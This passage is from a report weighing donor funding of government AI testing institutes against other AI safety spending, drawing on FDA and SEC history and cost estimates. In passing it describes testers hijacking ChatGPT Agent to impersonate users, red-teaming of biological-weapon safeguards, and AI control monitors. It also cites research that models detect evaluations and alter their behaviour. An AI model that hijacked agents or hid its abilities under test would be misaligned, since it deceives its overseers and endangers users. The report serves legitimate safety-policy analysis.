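The deadlines may have made some decisions worse. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that the FDA approved many drugs just before their deadlines. If a drug with a six-month deadline was still under review, it was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth.

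Among 337 drugs followed after approval, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. They had 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. If, for example, 5% of other drugs got a new black-box warning, about 15% of those approved near the deadline would get one.

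FDA officials disputed this research from the start. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers in an earlier 2008 version. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. His corrected figures showed severe safety problems in 15% of drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the others, compared with 14% and 3% originally (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*). In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said the 2012 paper also contained clear errors and ignored obvious alternative explanations.

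One such explanation is that difficult applications take longer to review and are more likely to conceal a problem. In that case, drugs approved near the deadline would have a worse record even if nobody had rushed. The study accounted for the type of disease and how new the drug was, but it couldn't measure every difficulty a reviewer saw. The link between deadlines and harm is plausible but not proven. Carpenter concluded that Congress should pay for more FDA staff and rely less on deadlines, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

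### The SEC's pay reform

The SEC's problem in 2002 was much like the one AI institutes have now. It paid its staff on the federal General Schedule, and finance firms paid roughly twice as much for similar work, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation* (2014). Staff were leaving quickly, and GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) found that shortages had delayed important work, including guidance for companies.

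Congress then let the SEC set its own pay, as other federal financial regulators could. The SEC left the General Schedule and created 17 pay grades (SEC, 2016). But Congress allowed higher pay before it provided the money for it. GAO therefore expected little immediate relief, and the SEC told Congress that the law would solve its recruitment and retention problems only with continued funding. The US centre could face the same problem if Congress loosened its pay rules without raising its budget.

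The effect of higher pay on recruitment and retention is hard to isolate. Congress increased the SEC's budget in 2003 and 2004 after a series of accounting scandals, according to a later GAO report. If the SEC hired more people or brought more cases in those years, the cause could be higher pay, a larger budget, or more fraud to investigate.

The evidence is better on another part of the reform, which tied pay rises to performance instead of giving them almost automatically. *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026) studied this change at the SEC and eight other financial regulators between 1981 and 2006. It used payroll records for 30,000 employees to compare agencies that had just adopted performance pay with agencies that hadn't yet.

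Performance pay led staff to produce 75% more new rulemaking documents, but it also raised voluntary departures by 43% to 57%. People who left after the change had starting salaries in their new jobs 53% to 69% higher than people who left the other agencies. Chen and colleagues think that staff worked harder and had more to show outside employers, while some disliked the less predictable pay or distrusted the ratings. Those who had taken a large pay cut to join the government were more likely to stay. The study tested how agencies set pay rises rather than how much they paid, so it doesn't show that higher salaries drive people away.

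If departures from an AI institute rose by half, from 20% of staff a year to 30%, the cost of a useful year of work would rise from $278,000 to about $294,000 on the turnover model used earlier. That would be worthwhile if each tester did 75% more useful work. But a count of documents doesn't measure the quality of the rules, and Chen and colleagues did not estimate whether the public was better off. An institute that rewarded testers for finished evaluations might get a lot of easy ones.

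*Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (Kalmenovitz, 2021) followed all the SEC's enforcement lawyers from 2002 to 2017 and used a change in the pay system to separate the effect of incentives from differences in talent. Lawyers who stood to gain more from promotion worked on more cases, especially ones involving severe misconduct, and won tougher settlements.

Some of this may come from the most ambitious SEC lawyers taking the best cases from their colleagues. If so, their own records overstate the rise in total enforcement. Tougher settlements are also only a step towards the goal of fewer investors losing money to fraud.

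### Paying for oversight with industry fees

A company that dislikes a regulator's findings can't simply stop paying a fee, as it could with the donations that AI companies already make to British programmes. Fees can also raise far more money than either institute gets from donors. The FDA's application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016. If AI developers paid the 2016 fee for ten models a year, roughly AISI's testing rate, they would contribute almost $24 million, more than twice the US centre's annual appropriation.

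The FDA has given up some of its freedom to set priorities in exchange for this income. Its power to charge fees expires every five years, so it negotiates with the industry before each renewal. *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached*, by the American watchdog group POGO, reports that officials held 70 closed meetings with drug company executives and lobbyists between September 2015 and January 2016. By then, drug makers were paying for almost three-quarters of the agency's oversight of prescription drugs. If the talks had failed, the FDA could have lost much of that money.

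The FDA writes down what it will do with the fees in a "commitment letter". One such letter promised more than 200 new staff and better monitoring of drugs already on sale, both of which help patients. It also promised new kinds of meetings between companies and FDA staff, as *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes. Even without bribes or threats, the agency comes to spend more of its time on what its funders most want, and drug companies want quick decisions.

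The effect of the money is hard to separate from the effects of the changes that came with it. Sidney Wolfe (2014), of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought industry funding had affected drug approvals, but that changes in law and attitude since 1992 had probably contributed too. Carpenter and his co-authors, however, found no evidence that larger or more politically active companies had gained more from the fee system than others.

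Fees can crowd out other funding too. The guide for emergency physicians argues that they give Congress less reason to fund the FDA. And fees secure an agency's budget only if the agency can keep them. Around 2000, fees on share trading and new securities brought in more than the SEC's budget, yet the SEC lacked the money to raise salaries. Many people saw the surplus as an unfair tax and wanted lower fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*.

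An AI testing fee would therefore need a law that let the institute keep the money. It would also need compulsory testing, or a charge that companies owed whether or not they took part. Testing is currently voluntary, so a developer could avoid a $2.4 million bill by refusing the test. A yearly levy on all large developers, set by a formula in law, would prevent this and leave developers less to negotiate over.

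### What carries over to AI

The table compares the conditions under which these regulators worked with those at the two AI institutes.

| | Savings bank supervisors | FDA | SEC | AISI and the US centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over companies | Could demand corrections | Can refuse a drug | Can take companies to court | Persuasion |
| What staff check | Capital and loans | Clinical trial results | Accounts and disclosures | Results of tests still under development |
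| Visible sign of failure | A bank collapses | A safety warning or withdrawal | Investors lose money | No agreed measure |

The difference in power matters most. Savings bank supervisors usually began by asking for a voluntary agreement, much as AISI does. But the banks knew that officials in Washington could remove their managers or order the banks to stop. A developer that ignores AISI faces no such order, so extra testers at AISI reduce harm only if companies choose to act on the testers' findings.

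The EU's AI Office is a much closer match. It has strong legal powers but few people to use them, rather like the Dallas office after its supervisors had left. The savings bank study is therefore a better argument for more staff in Brussels than in London.

Drug regulation also suggests that legal powers alone may not be enough. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more authority over drugs already on the market. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues studied 560 drugs from before and after the change and found no significant overall difference in how soon the FDA first acted on a safety problem, though some kinds of action came earlier (AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*).

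Because AI test methods are immature, extra staff could be either less or more valuable than in these older fields. A new AI tester may spend a year running tests that turn out to predict nothing, while a new bank supervisor can start with a balance sheet and a known capital requirement. But if the tester invents a good test, every institute and evaluator can use it, so the benefit spreads much further than that of one more drug review.

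Another difference is that a shortage of testers at AISI doesn't delay the model, because the developer releases it whether or not the tests are complete. At the FDA, a shortage of reviewers mostly delayed the drug, which the company couldn't sell until the review was finished. Suppose a full set of tests takes 60 weeks of staff time and the developer gives 30 days' access. Ten testers would need six weeks and miss the release. Twenty would need three, if the work could be divided evenly, so doubling the team would let AISI warn the developer in time. But testers working against a release date may also make the kind of mistakes that Carpenter suspected at the FDA.

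Outcomes will be harder to measure in AI than in any of these fields. Kandrac and Schlusche had many failures to study because about a quarter of savings banks outside the Dallas district failed. Studying AI oversight the same way would mean waiting for a comparable number of disasters. An institute could instead record how many serious weaknesses it reported, how many the developer fixed before release, and how many fixes still worked when retested. AISI was unable to retest the fixes properly for GPT-5.5.

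## Are the returns higher than for other AI safety spending?

The returns may be higher, but there isn't enough evidence to tell. Spending $1 million to lend experts to the US centre does about six times as much good as spending it on technical safety research under optimistic assumptions, and about a sixth as much under sceptical ones. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how much more a year's work achieves inside government than outside it, which nobody has measured.

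### Who says it is a bargain?

The best-known figure covers the whole AI safety field, not government testers specifically. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) claims that Coefficient Giving can typically find outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder. Some promising groups, such as conservative policy organisations, don't suit Good Ventures. Others want to limit its share of their income, so each dollar from another donor lets them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

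That matching effect is easy to overrate because Good Ventures would probably have spent its money on some other AI safety grant. Suppose a new donor's $1 million lets a think tank accept another $1 million from Good Ventures. The think tank gains $2 million, but in that case the field gains only the donor's $1 million, plus any benefit from moving Good Ventures' money to a better grantee. Coefficient Giving doesn't show how it arrived at two to five, and it is trying to attract donors.

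Its past grants are more relevant to government. It supported Cybench and LAB-Bench, two sets of test questions that evaluators use to check models' hacking and biology skills before release. It also funded BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained more than 4,500 people, including some who now work at AISI. A donor can therefore help government testers without giving money to the government.

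AISI staff make a more direct claim. Geoffrey Irving, the departing chief scientist, calls it an "extremely impactful place to work" in *Reflections on AISI*. In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, Bloom says much the same about the AISI research team he leads. He argues that politicians who want to regulate will need officials who know which rules would work, and that even without political interest in regulation, AISI can put some pressure on companies to improve by showing them that their safeguards fail. Both men were recruiting when they wrote this, though both chose to work there.

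The career adviser 80,000 Hours rates technical governance, a field that includes some government jobs, as "Recommended". In *Technical governance*, it tells well-suited readers that the field may be their best way to have a social impact. But a job that is excellent for the person who takes it can still be a poor use of a donor's money, because the donor adds nothing if the government would have paid the salary anyway.

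Policy groups mostly base their case on need. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes expertise inside government bodies as "uncomfortably scarce", and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the US centre lacks the resources and powers to assess the most advanced threats. They are probably right about the shortage, but a large need doesn't guarantee a high return, because the next million dollars might do little to meet it.

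### What would have to be true?

The argument for a high return starts with small budgets. The US centre's $11.0 million is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to grant from Good Ventures' money for AI in 2026, so a sum that is small for one large funder could make a large difference to the centre. The argument also requires room for more staff, because a budget can be small when the organisation can't use more. This is more plausible for the US centre, which could employ at most 44 technical people on its own budget, than for AISI, which already has money for posts it hasn't filled.

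The remaining premises concern what each person can achieve, and one is that government has access and authority that nobody else has. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, called his country's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said only the US shared it, according to ITPro's *Reports*. That may be true among governments, but researchers from METR, which is not part of any government, now work inside Anthropic. A government tester's real advantages are secret intelligence about threats and direct access to ministers.

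The other is that she can influence large decisions. Within days of arriving at AISI, Irving was helping to get the technical details of the Seoul Commitments right. These were safety promises that leading AI companies made at a summit in 2024. A few hours of that work might matter more than a year of research if the wording changed what the companies did. Irving adds that much of AISI's influence happens behind the scenes. That may well be true, but a donor can't check it.

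### What have the institutes changed?

The best-documented results are security flaws that a developer fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US centre found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. Then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent. This worked about half the time, letting them control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

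This fix came after release, although people often cite fixes before release as the point of government testing. The centre had early access to the product, but it attacked the version that was already public.

AISI's work with OpenAI comes closer. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the private reasoning of the AI monitors used to detect misuse. Each time AISI broke a safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it and AISI tried again. The work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports and continued through both products' releases that summer, so OpenAI probably made some of the fixes before release. Towards the end, searching for an attack that evaded every safeguard set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned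 an ordinary attacker before they found one.

These accounts are credible because they are specific and OpenAI is admitting to faults in its own products. They are also selective, since OpenAI chose what to disclose and wants to show that voluntary cooperation works. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that Anthropic credited government researchers with similar discoveries, but this is also a company's own account.

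It is much harder to tell what would have happened without the institutes. OpenAI's safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. Suppose AISI reported 12 weaknesses. If the other testers would have found ten of them before any attacker did, AISI added two discoveries. If they would have found none, AISI added all 12, and the same work was six times as valuable. OpenAI could probably estimate the overlap from its own records.

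AISI's own totals don't help much with this. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's then director (Beaumont, 2025), reports dozens of vulnerabilities found with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 in AI agents found with the security company Gray Swan. The 62,000 are probably successful attacks, many of which would exploit the same weakness, so the figure can't be compared with the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

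There is good evidence that others use AISI's tools. Governments and companies use Inspect, and Beaumont mentions that academics do too. In June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its evaluations. Other groups would no doubt have written something similar, but sharing one tool saves them that work and makes results easier to compare.

Credit is harder to divide for AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their developers. According to *Reflections on AISI*, no developer had such defences in place when AISI began studying them, but OpenAI and Anthropic now use monitors based on the idea. Coefficient Giving also lists the field among its successes, because it funded the pioneering work at Redwood Research. Both may have helped, so crediting each with the full benefit would count it twice.

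The evidence on policy is even weaker. AISI's letter to Burnham coincided with a major cyberattack, so the letter's effect on his decisions is hard to isolate. ITPro reports that two government pilots used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. That result is useful, but it counts as AISI's only if AISI ran the pilots or supplied their methods.

The record also has a downside. On 3 August 2026 AISI told OpenAI about an incident during a routine hacking test. OpenAI then promised to review how it works with outside testers, including when to let a model under test use the internet or run with lowered safeguards.

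### The case against

#### Are people scarcer than money?

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but have very few advisers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds signs that AI governance is short of people with the mix of technical and policy skills that the institutes want. If suitable people are that scarce, a grant to hire another tester mostly moves someone from one useful job to another.

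The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* shows that there is no shortage of interest. Most of the applicants probably couldn't test a frontier model, but if 1% could, that would be 37 people, close to the most the US centre's budget could pay for. In that case, training and selection might add more capacity than paying another salary.

Moving researchers between organizations can also do good, depending on where they come from. If Irving is right that safety teams at AI companies try too few strategies, AISI gains more than Google DeepMind loses when a researcher like him moves. The net benefit is much less clear when AISI hires from METR.

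Irving also points out that AISI's work is sometimes valuable because AISI is in government, and sometimes just because it employs talented independent researchers. This weakens the case for paying for government staff, because a donor can fund such researchers elsewhere, without federal pay caps or residency rules. Only work that needs a government should count in favour of funding government staff.

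#### Can the institutes grow fast enough?

The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) questions whether the US should try to keep hundreds of specialists permanently at competitive salaries. It says this would cost too much and that pay ceilings would probably make it impossible anyway. It also argues that people working at the frontier have more current knowledge than permanent officials, and recommends that the government be able to call in outside experts during a crisis.

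The point about cost is weaker than it looks. At $422,000 each, the top of the companies' usual range in Europe, 300 specialists would cost about $127 million a year, which is more than 11 times the US centre's budget but trivial for the federal government. The pay ceilings are a real obstacle, but outsiders called in during a crisis would arrive too late for tests before release, and they would still need officials who knew whom to call and what to ask. Slow growth is also a better argument against a $50 million expansion than against lending the centre three experts.

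#### What good is a test without power?

AISI can't make a developer change a model or delay its release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI on six criteria. It rates AISI "adequate" on two, "strained" on three, and "failing" on the power to correct or stop a dangerous system. These are one person's ratings, and Rost says another analyst might disagree on borderline cases.

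Two parliamentary committees share his concern about power. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those whose risks they consider unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The business and science committee wants a separate regulator that could pause risky training or forbid a release, using technical evidence from AISI. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee also wants legal powers of access to models.

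OpenAI's fixes show that testers can achieve something by persuasion when the company wants to cooperate. Testers hired now could also become more useful later. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Parliament creates the regulator, and that this would make each tester three times as valuable. The expected value of an already trained tester is then 1.6 times what it would be if no such law were possible. If the government waited to hire until the law passed, the new regulator's staff would probably spend their first year or two learning the job.

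#### Could testing make people feel too safe?

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Rost cites research in which frontier models could tell with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated, and could adjust their behaviour. If testers find nothing, ministers may worry less, and a company may tell customers that the government has examined its model. In the worst case, the model goes on sale sooner than it would have without a test.

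AISI tries to prevent this by refusing to certify models as safe, and its best-known findings have been alarming. Bloom, who works at AISI and so is judging his own workplace, thinks the pressures to overstate and understate risks roughly cancel out there. He argues that senior staff have little reason to please the leading companies because they could already work for them and have chosen not to, although he admits that some junior staff may hope for such jobs. A better reply is that spotting a model that hides its abilities takes skilled testers, so if testing continued with fewer of them, a false "all clear" would be more likely.

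The worry is more serious in the US, where much of the testing has become secret. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the president's June 2026 order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for which models count as "covered" and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside can catch a mistake. Adding staff to the US centre does little to fix this while the centre can't publish.

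#### Would the government just spend less?

Officials who know that a donor will pay for testers have less reason to ask for a budget. There is no direct evidence of this at either institute. The Treasury promised AISI an extra £120 million eight months after OpenAI's £5.6 million gift to the Alignment Project became public, so the gift evidently didn't deter ministers from funding AISI. But it paid for outside research rather than AISI's core staff. Loans of experts to the US centre also seem fairly unlikely to reduce its budget, because Congress doesn't see them in the centre's budget line and three people are too few to change it.

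### One estimate, two answers

Suppose a donor has $1 million and wants to compare experts on loan to the US centre with a grant for technical research. The unit of value is the good that one additional year of a technical researcher's work does. The loan is then worth

staff-years bought × additional share × chance of survival × value per staff-year.

If each expert costs $300,000 a year, $1 million buys 3.3 staff-years. The additional share is the part of that work that adds to AI safety overall, after subtracting what the experts would otherwise have done and any public money the grant displaces. Survival means the centre still exists and can use the work. The 90% and 70% are the yearly chances of survival used earlier.

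The research grant also hires people away from other jobs, so its estimate needs the same adjustment. At $250,000 a year, $1 million buys four researcher-years. If half of that work is additional, the grant is worth two units.

| | Hopeful | Break-even | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-years bought | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Additional share | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of survival | 90% | 80% | 70% |
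| Value per staff-year (research = 1) | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total value of the loan | 12.0 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Compared with the research grant | 6 times | Equal | About a sixth |

The answer depends mainly on the value per staff-year. Under the hopeful inputs, the loan is still worth 4.7 times as much as the research grant if only the chance of survival changes to 70%, and 2.3 times as much if only the additional share falls to 30%. But if only the value per staff-year falls to 0.5, the loan is worth 0.6 times as much as the grant. Under the sceptical inputs, raising the value per staff-year to 5 is the only single change that makes the loan worth more than the grant.

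This result partly reflects the ranges in the table, since the value per staff-year varies by a factor of ten and the other inputs by less than three. But the wide range for value per staff-year is justified. Uncertainty about overlap with other testers' work was enough to change the value of AISI's reports to OpenAI sixfold, even without including uncertainty about how much harm each flaw might have done.

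A year of work at the centre has to be worth 0.8 years of research on the hopeful inputs, or 2.9 years on the sceptical ones. A biological weapons expert who can use secret intelligence, and whom the centre could not otherwise hire, might well exceed the higher figure. An engineer who repeats tests that the developer and METR have already run probably wouldn't reach the lower one. Which post the money funds therefore matters more to a donor than the average return on government capacity.

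A donor who switched to advocacy would still have to guess what each staff-year was worth. A $1 million campaign that raised the chance of the centre's $17 million increase by two percentage points, for three years, would produce about four expected staff-years, close to the 3.3 from the loan.

The estimate also leaves out the risk of false reassurance. If a reassuring but wrong result led a company to release a dangerous model sooner, that year's testing could have negative value, which is worse than the sceptical column allows.

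### What else could the money do?

The estimate compares government work with an average year of research, but nobody seems to have measured what the next dollar of technical research achieves either. The return on technical research may be falling, given how much money is available. According to the rough figures in *AI safety funder bulletin*, the funders below expected to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

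| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Total | $490m | $1,700m |

If the number of good researchers didn't triple along with the funding, some of the extra money will go to weaker projects or higher salaries. A government grant would then have to achieve less to match the returns on other AI safety spending. The extra money also lets more non-profits outbid government for staff, as METR already can.

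Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that the field was still badly underfunded, since philanthropists gave roughly 20 times as much to climate. With $1.7 billion from these four funders and no change in climate giving, the ratio would be between five and nine. Neither ratio measures how much good an additional dollar would do.

The most impressive leverage figure in AI safety is for hiring grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in her first year, but that without her the money would usually be given a year later. If a year's delay destroys a fifth of the money's value, she saves $6 million. If she costs $200,000 to employ, her leverage is 30, compared with 150 if she were credited with the full $30 million. A leverage of 30 is still five times the hopeful figure for the US centre,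 but a donor can't get that return by funding more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, which can already afford the salaries and often hires fewer than it planned to.

A commenter on the post asked why, if money is so plentiful, organisations such as METR, Apollo and the training programme MATS could each still use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some groups want other funders, some are waiting for staff to review them, and some could use more money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. So donors can still make good grants, particularly to groups that want other funders or are waiting for review.

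A donor with no ties to AI companies can fund some groups that company-linked donors can't. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation, which expects to be one of the largest funders. It also argues that money for unlimited lobbying is especially scarce, because few donors will give up the tax deduction. A campaign for the US centre's budget could use that lobbying money, whereas almost any donor could fund a loan of experts. A donor who can fund lobbying therefore has more reason to choose the campaign than the calculation for an ordinary dollar suggests.
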